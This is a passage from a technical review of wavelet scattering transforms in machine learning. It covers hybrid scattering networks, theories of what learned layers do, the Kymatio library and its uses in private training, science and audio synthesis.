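Oyallon and colleagues also took the Fourier transform of the first learned layer's weights over the orientation of the wavelets and found most of the energy at low frequencies. The layer therefore mostly averages over neighbouring orientations, which makes it less sensitive to small rotations. The network learned this invariance in training, but it might also have been built in by hand. Setting 80% of the layer's Fourier coefficients to zero, without retraining, raised the error by only two percentage points.

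The second hybrid replaced the early layers of ResNet-18, a deeper and more accurate network, with scattering and kept ten learned layers. Its top-1 error was 31.3%, against 31.1% for ResNet-18. The fixed layers reduced the depth but not the number of learned weights, which was 12.8 million against 11.7 million for ResNet-18. ResNet-200, a much larger network, had an error of 21.7%.

The hybrids were most useful when there were few labels. With 500 training images from CIFAR-10, a hybrid had an error of 45.3%, against 53.5% for a comparable network learned from scratch. With 1,000 images, the hybrid's advantage was only two percentage points. On the full training set, the best hybrid had an error of 6.9%, against 4.0% for the best fully learned network.

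Matching ResNet-18 shows that scattering keeps the information that the later layers need. It is much weaker evidence that ResNet-18's early layers work like scattering, because millions of learned weights can adapt to many different inputs. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods* (2021), Thiry, Arbel and colleagues got good accuracy from a simple first layer without wavelets. They collected small patches from the training images, rescaled them to remove the correlations between neighbouring pixels, and described each new image by its similarity to these patches. With a linear classifier, this did about as well on CIFAR-10 as more elaborate kernel methods, which had errors of roughly 10–13%. On ImageNet it beat earlier representations that involved no learning. Patches work well even though they have no stability theorem, so good accuracy from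 a simple first layer is not evidence for wavelets in particular.

### One learned dictionary

*Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (2019), by Zarka, Thiry, Angles and Mallat, reduced the learned part to one matrix and a classifier. The matrix $D$ is a dictionary, whose columns are typical patterns of scattering coefficients. For the coefficients $\beta$ at each position, the network looks for a short list of patterns that add up to approximately $\beta$:

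$$\min_z \tfrac{1}{2}\|Dz - \beta\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises a poor approximation, and the second penalises using many patterns. The network minimises their sum in a series of layers that all use the same dictionary, with the second penalty starting high and gradually falling. It discards small variations that match no pattern well, which brings images of the same class closer together.

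This network was more accurate than AlexNet on ImageNet. Its single dictionary is easier to analyse than the three 1×1 layers of the earlier hybrid, because each layer carries out one step of a known optimisation method. But the mathematics does not explain what the learned patterns represent or why they help tell classes apart.

### Separation and concentration

Zarka, Guth and Mallat (2020), in *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks*, came closest to a theory of what the learned layers do. They start from the observation that trained networks gradually move the averages of different classes apart and pull the members of each class together. The Fisher ratio measures both effects. Let $\mu_c$ be the average of class $c$, measured from the overall average, and let $\Sigma_W$ be the covariance within a class, averaged over the classes. The ratio is

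$$\text{average over } c \text{ of } \left\|\Sigma_W^{-1/2}\mu_c\right\|^2$$

This ratio is the squared distance of a class average from the centre, divided by the variance within classes. Suppose two classes have averages of −1 and 1 on a single axis, each with a variance of 4. The ratio is 0.25 and the classes overlap heavily. If the variance falls to 0.25, the ratio rises to 4 and a threshold separates most of the examples.

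A linear step cannot improve the ratio, so any improvement must come from the non-linear steps. Zarka and colleagues use two such steps, each for a different purpose.

The first is the ReLU, which gives different surfaces different averages. A wavelet's response swings more widely around zero for a rough surface than for a smooth one, but both responses average zero, so no linear classifier can use the averages to tell them apart. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero. If the responses follow a bell curve, the average becomes about 0.4 times the standard deviation, so standard deviations of 1 and 3 give averages of 0.4 and 1.2.

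They prove that this step never worsens the best linear classifier or the Fisher ratio if the filters come in pairs of opposite sign. The original response $u$ is then the difference between two outputs, $\max(u,0) - \max(-u,0)$, so any linear classifier that worked on the input can be rebuilt on the output. The result holds for any data, and wavelets meet the condition when the network uses each one at four phases, 90 degrees apart. However, the number of channels multiplies at every layer, so the network has to discard some, and the guarantee does not cover discarding them.

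The second step is soft-thresholding, which moves every value towards zero by a fixed amount $\lambda$ and sets values smaller than $\lambda$ in magnitude to zero. With $\lambda = 1$, a value of 3 becomes 2 and a value of 0.4 becomes 0. This is a standard way to remove "noise", which here means the variation within a class.

The proof for this step needs a model of the data. Each class is a collection of round Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions, with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The centres of the clouds must be sparse, meaning that after a suitable rotation a few coordinates are large and the rest decay at least as fast as $r^{-s}$, where $r$ is a coordinate's rank by size and $s > 1/2$. If $V$ is the spread of the centres within a class, thresholding changes the total variance within classes as follows:

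$$V + \sigma^2 d \quad\longrightarrow\quad 2V + O\!\left(\sigma^{2-1/s}\log d\right)$$

When $d$ grows from a thousand to a million, the noise term on the left grows a thousandfold, while the one on the right only doubles. The class averages move little, so they stay apart. Zarka and colleagues acknowledge that these bounds are not precise enough to prove how much the Fisher ratio increases. They also assume that images follow the model, and did not verify this.

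Their full network repeats the two steps at each scale. In the first, fixed wavelets and a ReLU separate the averages, and a learned 1×1 convolution reduces the number of channels. In the second, another learned 1×1 convolution increases the number of channels, soft-thresholding shrinks their values, and the transpose of that convolution's matrix reduces the number of channels again. The network has eight layers for CIFAR-10 and twelve for ImageNet.

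| Network | Learned parts | CIFAR-10 error | ImageNet top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Linear classifier | 60.5% | – |
| Fixed scattering | Linear classifier | 27.7% | 73.0% |
| Scattering with learned channel reduction | 1×1 convolutions and classifier | 12.8% | 42.3% |
| The same with soft-thresholding | More 1×1 convolutions | 8.0% | 31.4% |
| The same with a thresholded ReLU | More 1×1 convolutions | 7.6% | 29.7% |
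| Ordinary ResNet | Everything | 8.8% (ResNet-20) | 30.2% (ResNet-18) |

On CIFAR-10, fixed wavelets cut the error of classifying raw pixels by more than half, and learned channel mixing removed most of the rest. On ImageNet, channel mixing accounted for most of the accuracy. The best version used a ReLU with a threshold, which can both separate the classes and concentrate each one, rather than the soft-thresholding that the theorem covers.

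The position of the learned layers also mattered. Earlier hybrids, which placed all the learning after the scattering transform, had nearly twice the error. Zarka and colleagues concluded that the network has to learn at every scale.

This is strong evidence that a network can reach ResNet-18's accuracy without learning any spatial filters. The explanation is less complete because that accuracy depends heavily on the learned matrices, whose mathematical properties the paper called a major open issue. Some evidence suggests that ordinary training finds similar filters. When Zarka and colleagues let a small two-layer network learn its own spatial filters, many became oriented, oscillating waves that resembled wavelets.

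ResNet-18 is now a historical reference point. By 2022, Yu, Wang and colleagues had reached a top-1 error of 9.0% on ImageNet with CoCa, a model pretrained on billions of images, many paired with text. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are now close to saturated. The scattering results help explain networks of about 2015, and it is unclear how much of the explanation applies to the much larger models that replaced them.

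### Phase or sparsity?

The 2020 network used both a ReLU and a threshold, so it was unclear from its results which mattered more. Guth, Zarka and Mallat tested the two separately in *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks* (2022). Like scattering, one set of networks kept the amplitude of each wavelet response and discarded the phase, which indicates a pattern's exact position. Another set kept the phase and set small amplitudes to zero, in line with the sparsity explanation.

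Discarding the phase was enough for the networks to match ResNets of similar depth. Thresholding the amplitude instead made them considerably worse, for a reason similar to the one in the example of rough and smooth surfaces. Objects appear at arbitrary positions, so the phase is nearly random and the responses average to zero in every class. Thresholding leaves these averages at zero, while taking the modulus gives each class a different average.

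This comparison is better evidence about mechanism than matching accuracy alone, because one of the two explanations fails. It also supports Mallat's original choice of the modulus. But the experiment used networks designed around wavelets, and an ordinary ResNet has no explicit phase to discard. A pair of ReLU filters can approximate discarding the phase, but it is harder to show that trained networks rely on this.

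### A statistical model of the learned weights

*A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2024), by Guth, Ménard, Rochette and Mallat, turns to the learned matrices themselves. Two networks trained from different random starting points end up with different weights but perform about equally well. The paper's "rainbow" model treats the weights of each neuron as a random draw,

$$w = C^{1/2} g$$

where $g$ is pure Gaussian noise and $C$ is a covariance matrix learned for that layer. Because the previous layer is random too, the model first rotates its output to line it up with a common reference. In this model, training determines which directions each layer amplifies, and the individual weights are otherwise noise.

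One test was to estimate the weight covariances of scattering networks trained on CIFAR-10, draw new weights with the same covariances, and measure the accuracy. Sufficiently wide networks with these resampled weights performed about as well as the trained ones. The covariances also had low rank, so each layer mostly used a small number of directions. This reduces what has to be explained from millions of weights to one matrix per layer, but it doesn't explain why training arrives at those matrices. The evidence for treating the weights as Gaussian is also strongest in networks whose spatial filters were already wavelets.

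### Why diffusion models generalise

The group's interests have since moved towards models that generate data, the subject of five of the seven papers from 2022 to 2024 on ML Anthology's *Mallat, Stephane* page. The most relevant here is *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* (2024), by Kadkhodaie, Guth, Simoncelli and Mallat. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in small steps to produce an image. It could do this by memorising its training images, so the question is when it learns something more general.

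Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained two networks on non-overlapping sets of face photographs, then used both to generate images from the same noise. With small training sets, each network reproduced its own training images. With about 100,000 images each, the two networks generated nearly the same new face, so they must have learned nearly the same distribution.

The paper then examined how the networks remove noise. Near a given image, a network acts as though it splits the image into a sum of patterns and shrinks the weak ones, much like soft-thresholding. The patterns oscillate and follow the contours of the image. The networks used such patterns even for artificial images where others would have worked better, which suggests that this tendency comes from the architecture and not only from the data. The result extends the tradition of wavelet analysis, but it is not evidence for the scattering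 transform, because the networks learned all their filters and the patterns adapt to each image, which fixed wavelets cannot do.

### Can training keep the wavelets?

Another way to get more accuracy than a fixed transform gives is to learn some of its parameters. In *Parametric Scattering Networks* (2022), Gauthier, Thérien and colleagues kept every filter a Morlet wavelet but learned its scale, orientation, frequency and elongation. This improved substantially on standard scattering when training images were few, so the usual evenly spaced wavelets are not always the best choice.

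Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, allow more freedom. They start with a convolutional network whose weights compute a scattering transform exactly, with all connections between unrelated channels set to zero. They first train only the classifier, then train all the weights with a penalty $\lambda$ on the distance from their starting values. They aim to explain the particular trained weights, not just the architecture. A filter that stays close to a wavelet of known scale and orientation still has a known role.

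They also prove that a short distance limits overfitting. If $R$ is the largest distance the weights may move and $M$ is the number of training images, their bound on the difference between training and test error grows roughly as $R/\sqrt{M}$. Halving the distance lowers the bound about as much as quadrupling the data. They use the bound to guide design and do not calculate its value for the trained networks.

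The tests used four collections: DTD (everyday textures), EuroSAT (satellite images), MinC-2500 (materials in ordinary photographs) and SuroTex (a large texture collection). The errors with all the training data on the first three were:

| Network | DTD | EuroSAT | MinC-2500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scattering | 64.6% | 12.9% | 59.4% |
| Same architecture, random start | 65.9% | 8.0% | 44.6% |
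| Scattering start, no penalty | 56.8% | 5.6% | 42.8% |
| Scattering start, $\lambda = 1$ | 59.2% | 8.0% | 50.0% |
| Zarka and colleagues' design | 78.1% | 8.1% | 30.4% |

Starting from scattering helped in every case, and it helped more when there was little data. With eight or nine images per class from EuroSAT, the unpenalised network had an error of 35.2% when it started from scattering and 54.6% when it started at random. With one image per class from SuroTex, the errors were 39.9% and 51.0% respectively.

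On MinC-2500, the penalty reduced the gap between training and test accuracy from 20 percentage points to 3, as the theory predicts. But this was partly because the network fit the training data less well, and the test error rose by seven points. MinC-2500 is also the least texture-like collection, and the design of Zarka and colleagues, which keeps the wavelets fixed and learns much more channel mixing, was better there by a wide margin. On DTD, which has few training images, the same design fit those images almost perfectly but did worse than fixed scattering.

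Zhang and colleagues checked whether the trained filters were still wavelets by finding the closest Morlet wavelet to each one. Filters that started as wavelets stayed much closer to Morlet wavelets than filters that started at random, even when both had moved the same distance. With $\lambda = 1$, their orientations, frequencies and widths hardly changed. Without a penalty, they changed substantially on every collection except EuroSAT, and the worst filters drifted further as the training set grew. The most accurate versions were therefore generally harder to interpret. The checks also covered only individual filters, and a network can keep its wavelets while learning to combine their responses in ways that nobody has explained.

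## What does Kymatio do, and who uses it?

Kymatio is an open-source library for computing scattering transforms in the Python programming language. Its name is Greek for "wavelet". Before it, Mallat's students and collaborators mostly wrote separate programs for the signals they were working on. ENS lists a November 2013 version of ScatNet, by Sifre and Andén, and several successors. Andreux, Angles and colleagues (2020), in *Kymatio*, compare the main ones with their own library:

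| Package | Signals | Language | Runs on GPUs | Core developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScatNet | 1D, 2D | MATLAB | No | 5 |
| ScatNetLight | 2D | MATLAB | No | 2 |
| Scattering.m | 1D | MATLAB | No | 1 |
| PyScatWave | 2D | Python | Yes | 3 |
| PyScatHarm | 3D | Python | Yes | 1 |
| Kymatio | 1D, 2D, 3D | Python | Yes | 15 |

No earlier package covered all three kinds of signal. The two that ran on graphics processors (GPUs), which deep learning depends on, handled only one kind each. The developers of these packages combined their work and released Kymatio on 17 November 2018, aiming for stable, easy-to-use software rather than as many features as possible. The journal paper followed in January 2020.

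### How it computes the transform

The 1D version is for sound and other time series, the 2D version for images, and the 3D version for volumes such as the electron density of a molecule. The 3D version uses a different family of wavelets and combines their responses so that, after averaging, the result does not depend on the molecule's orientation.

Sliding a filter across a signal is slow when the filter is wide. Kymatio instead takes the Fourier transform of the signal, filters it with one multiplication per frequency, and transforms the result back. Since the envelope of a wavelet response varies slowly, the library also keeps only a fraction of the samples at each stage.

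Memory was a harder problem. The paths form a tree in which each first wavelet branches into several second wavelets. ScatNet worked through this tree level by level, so it had to store every first-layer envelope before starting on the second layer. In *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* (2018), Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues estimated that a batch of 256 colour images, each 256×256 pixels, would need at least 6 GB for these intermediate results alone, when a typical GPU had 12 GB.

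PyScatWave therefore went through the tree depth first, and Kymatio does the same. For each first wavelet, it computes all the second-order paths that begin with it, saves their small averaged outputs, and reuses the memory for the next wavelet. For an $N \times N$ image, this stores at most $5N^2$ numbers, or about 330,000 for one colour channel of a 256×256 image. The older method needed 2 million or more. PyScatWave processed 128 colour images of this size in 0.71 seconds with $J = 2$, whereas ScatNetLight took 160 seconds. Much of the speedup came from running on a GPU instead of an ordinary processor.

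Like most applications of scattering, Kymatio stops at order two, since higher orders take a lot of computation and usually add little.

The library is also differentiable, unlike any of the earlier packages in the table. It can calculate how a small change in the input would change each coefficient, information used to train neural networks. A programmer can therefore put a scattering transform in the middle of a network and still train the layers before it. The transform can also be used as a loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. For example, a network that generates sounds can be trained to make their scattering coefficients match those of a recording.

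### A worked example

The following code applies the transform to a random greyscale image of 32×32 pixels, with $J = 2$ and the default of eight orientations:

```python
import torch
from kymatio.torch import Scattering2D

scattering = Scattering2D(J=2, shape=(32, 32))
Sx = scattering(torch.randn(1, 1, 32, 32))
```

The result contains 81 maps of 8×8 numbers. With $L$ orientations, the number of maps is

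$$1 + JL + \tfrac{1}{2}J(J-1)L^2 = 1 + 16 + 64 = 81$$

The single map of order zero is a blurred copy of the image. Two scales and eight orientations give 16 maps of order one. For order two, the second wavelet must be coarser than the first, so one pair of scales and 8 × 8 pairs of orientations give 64 maps. Each map has one value for every four pixels in each direction, because the averaging window is $2^2 = 4$ pixels wide.

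The transform turns the 1,024 pixels into 5,184 numbers, so it does not compress the image at this setting. A wider window gives more invariance and fewer numbers. With $J = 3$, the transform produces 217 maps of 4×4, or 3,472 numbers. *Scattering Transform Based Image Clustering using Projection onto Orthogonal Complement* (2020), an early use of Kymatio by outside researchers, has the same count. With $J = 5$, the window covers the whole image and only 681 numbers remain.

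### Releases and upkeep

The first Kymatio release listed on piwheels is a test version from December 2018. Version 0.1.0 followed in June 2019, 0.2.0 in March 2020 and 0.3.0 on 5 September 2022. In December 2026, 0.3.0 was still the current version on the Python Package Index. It works with PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras, JAX, NumPy and scikit-learn. The developers say that on a GPU it runs roughly 100 times as fast as MATLAB code on an ordinary processor for images, and 10 times as fast for 1D and 3D signals.

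Work on the code continued after that release. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, recorded a change on 28 January 2025 and counted 734 commits by 47 people. In about the year to early 2025, users and developers opened seven issues and seven pull requests (proposed changes to the code), and the pull requests took an average of five days to close. This looks like light maintenance of a mature library.

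SciVal, a research database, lists 122 citations of the paper by Andreux and colleagues. That is modest for machine learning software, but it leaves out people who use the library without citing it and people who use scattering through other software. Seydoux and Steinmann's *Scatseisnet*, for example, is a separate library for earthquake recordings, and MATLAB has its own scattering functions.

### Training on private data

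Fixed features are useful when a model has to be trained without revealing its training data. Differential privacy formalizes this requirement by limiting how much adding or removing one example can change the probability of any outcome. The change may be a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, apart from a small allowance for failure. A smaller $\varepsilon$ is stricter. The factor is about 2.7 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 20 at $\varepsilon = 3$. The standard method, DP-SGD, limits each example's influence on a training step and then adds random noise.

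The noise added in differentially private training makes it hard to learn good features from scratch. Scattering features don't depend on the private data, so they use none of the privacy budget, and only the classifier has to be trained with noise. In *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, Tramèr and Boneh (2020) found that linear classifiers on scattering features clearly outperformed networks trained end to end at moderate privacy budgets, even though the scattering models had more weights to train. The networks needed about ten times as much private data to overtake them. Tramèr and Boneh's published code computes the features with Kymatio.

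*Self-Supervised Pretraining for Differentially Private Learning* (2022) later found that features learned in advance worked better than scattering. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (2026) describes a method that first trains a network on images generated by random processes, so it needs no real public photographs. This method also beat scattering, even when only a linear classifier was trained on the private data. The two methods are closely comparable because neither learns its features from real images, and the result suggests that wavelets were a good substitute for learned features but not the best one.

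Training a network from scratch with differential privacy remains difficult. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports a best DP-SGD accuracy of 56.4% on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 1$, for a type of network that exceeds 95% without privacy.

### Scientific images and molecules

Scientists often have few labelled examples, and scattering did best in the classification experiments when labelled examples were scarce. In *How to quantify fields or textures?*, Cheng and Ménard (2021) introduced scattering to astronomers and others as an alternative to the power spectrum, which is often too limited, and to convolutional networks, which need large training sets.

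In *Bayesian Scattering*, Fichera, Ivkovic and colleagues (2026) use the scattering transform to predict a quantity from an image and estimate how far off the prediction might be. They feed the scattering coefficients to a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts from similar training examples and gives less certain predictions when there are none. They follow Kymatio's implementation for local averaging and recommend the library for both 2D and 3D data. They present the method as a simple baseline for judging more complex ones, not as the most accurate available.

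The tests used 1,000 training images and deliberately took the test images from somewhere else. One task was to count the pixels that belong to cell nuclei in tissue images from a different institution. Scattering had a typical error of 392 pixels, compared with 447 for the best pretrained network features, used with the same kind of Gaussian process, and 475 for the average of five small networks trained from scratch. The best pretrained features did best at predicting household wealth from satellite images of African countries absent from the training set, with an error of 0.53, compared with 0.64 for scattering and 0.63 for the networks trained from scratch.

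The networks trained from scratch were badly overconfident on both tasks. Fichera and colleagues attribute scattering's reasonable uncertainty estimates partly to its fixed features, which cannot overfit. But the Gaussian process probably matters more, because pretrained features combined with one also gave reasonable estimates, while small neural networks trained on scattering coefficients were extremely overconfident in a test on skin images.

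Fichera and colleagues also used the method to search for molecules with a desired property. The program started with 50 random molecules from QM9, a standard chemical database, then chose 50 more one at a time, based on its predictions and their uncertainty. With 3D scattering, it did about as well as with Uni-Mol, a transformer pretrained specifically on molecules. On a smaller set of flat molecules, the search with 2D scattering came close to the best molecule in about ten steps, and the search with Uni-Mol took somewhat longer.

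### Scattering across time and pitch

The most sustained work using scattering as a training tool is in audio, and Vincent Lostanlen and colleagues in Nantes and London have done much of it. This work relies on joint time-frequency scattering, which fixes a weakness of the ordinary transform when applied to sound.

Ordinary scattering analyses each frequency band separately. A note that glides upwards passes through the low bands before the high ones. Averaging each band over time discards this order, so a rising glide and the same glide played backwards get nearly the same coefficients. The same problem with vertical and horizontal bars led Sifre and Mallat to filter over position and angle together.

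Joint scattering treats the first-layer envelopes as an image, with time on one axis and the logarithm of frequency on the other. The second wavelet extends over both:

$$S_2 = \big|\,|x \star \psi_\lambda| \star \Psi_{\alpha,\beta,\theta}\,\big| \star \Phi_{T,F}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of change in time, $\beta$ is the rate of change across pitch, and $\theta$ is the direction, up or down. A wavelet with $\alpha = 4$ cycles per second and $\beta = 2$ cycles per octave responds most strongly to a glide of $4/2 = 2$ octaves per second. The window $\Phi_{T,F}$ averages over time, and also over pitch if the user wants the result to ignore small changes of key.

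Andén wrote the first program for time-frequency scattering in 2014 and Lostanlen wrote another in 2015, both in MATLAB. In *Differentiable Time-Frequency Scattering on GPU*, Muradeli, Vahidi and colleagues (2022) extended Kymatio with the first version that supported automatic differentiation and ran on GPUs. They tested it on 4,096 synthetic chirps that varied in pitch, speed of glide and speed of tremolo. Distances between the coefficients reflected all three properties, while standard speech features captured only pitch clearly. Ordinary scattering with the same eight wavelets per octave missed the tremolo. It captured all three properties when it used one broad wavelet per octave, but pitch was then less precise.

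Lostanlen and Han (2024), in *Musical Metamerism with Time-Frequency Scattering*, describe Kymatio's implementation of time-frequency scattering. It cannot go through the scattering tree depth first, because each second wavelet spans several frequency bands and needs all their envelopes in memory at once. They use it to create a "metamer" of a recording, a different waveform that should sound similar, by repeatedly adjusting noise to bring its coefficients closer to those of the recording. They also cite an earlier study in which distances between joint time-frequency scattering coefficients predicted how similar 31 listeners found various instrumental playing techniques. The composer Florian Hecker has used this kind of resynthesis in several works, beginning with the opera *FAVN* in 2016.

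### Matching synthesiser sounds with SCRAPL

A neural network can be trained to find the synthesiser settings that would reproduce a given sound. During training, the synthesiser plays the settings the network predicts, and a loss compares the result with the original. The gradient (the direction in which to change the weights) passes back through the loss and the synthesiser to the network. The usual loss compares spectrograms moment by moment, which works poorly if the sounds are slightly out of step. For example, two drum hits a few milliseconds apart may sound identical but have different spectrograms. Joint scattering tolerates such shifts, but it requires a lot of computation.

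Mitcheltree, Lostanlen and colleagues (2026), in *SCRAPL*, reduce the cost by computing one randomly chosen path at each training step. Their program uses the version of joint scattering that Muradeli and colleagues built from Kymatio. With $P$ paths, they write the full loss as an average of single-path losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\mathcal{L}_p$$

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so if every path is equally likely to be chosen, the expected single-path gradient equals the full gradient. The single-path gradient is therefore an unbiased estimate, but any one draw can be far off. If three paths have gradients of 9, 0 and 3 for some weight, the full gradient is 4, and no single draw gives that value. The main experiment had 315 paths, which respond to very different rates and scales.

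Mitcheltree and colleagues reduce the noise in three ways:

- **Separate running averages.** Adam, a standard training method, smooths each gradient using those from recent steps. That makes little sense when consecutive gradients come from different paths, so SCRAPL keeps a separate running average for each path.
- **A memory of past updates.** SCRAPL stores the latest update for every path. At each step it takes the new update, subtracts the old one for the same path, and adds the average of all the stored ones. Each step thus reflects the other paths too, even though the program computes only one.
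- **Choosing useful paths more often.** Before training, the program estimates which paths respond most to the synthesiser's controls, then samples those more frequently. This makes the gradient biased, so the proof no longer applies, but the results were better.

The main test used a granular synthesiser, which builds a texture from many short sounds at random times. The network had to recover how dense the sounds were and how steeply they glided. The errors below are relative to that of the full scattering loss, and the times are for one calculation of the loss and its gradient:

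| Loss | Relative error | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full joint scattering | 1 | 1,730 ms | 13.0 GB |
| SCRAPL | 1.5 | 90 ms | 2.5 GB |
| Spectrogram losses (four kinds) | 4.6–8.7 | 17–26 ms | 0.7 GB |
| Pretrained audio networks (two) | 3.8–3.9 | 29–76 ms | 1.4–2.0 GB |

Mitcheltree and colleagues report that the full loss is five times more accurate than the alternatives but needs 25 times more computation, and that SCRAPL is within a factor of two of the full loss on accuracy and of the alternatives on computation. The timings in the table are less favourable to SCRAPL, which takes three to five times as long as the spectrogram losses. It also needs about 6,000 steps to reach the same level of error that the full loss reaches in 1,400. Since each step is 19 times faster, the total time spent on the loss should still be roughly a fifth as long. The full loss needed so much computation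 that they ran it only once, compared with 20 times for the others, so the exact accuracy ratio is uncertain.

Even without any of the three refinements, random paths had a relative error of 2.4, lower than every alternative except the full loss. Of the three, only the memory of past updates reduced the final error by a statistically clear amount, and it also halved the fluctuations during training.

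SCRAPL did less well on recordings of the Roland TR-808, a drum machine with 14 settings to recover. The full scattering loss was best on most measures. Unlike the spectrogram losses, SCRAPL reproduced the initial hit well even when the sounds were misaligned in time, but it was poor at reproducing the quieter decay that follows. Mitcheltree and colleagues suspect that only a few low-frequency paths carry information about the decay, and that random sampling picks them too rarely.
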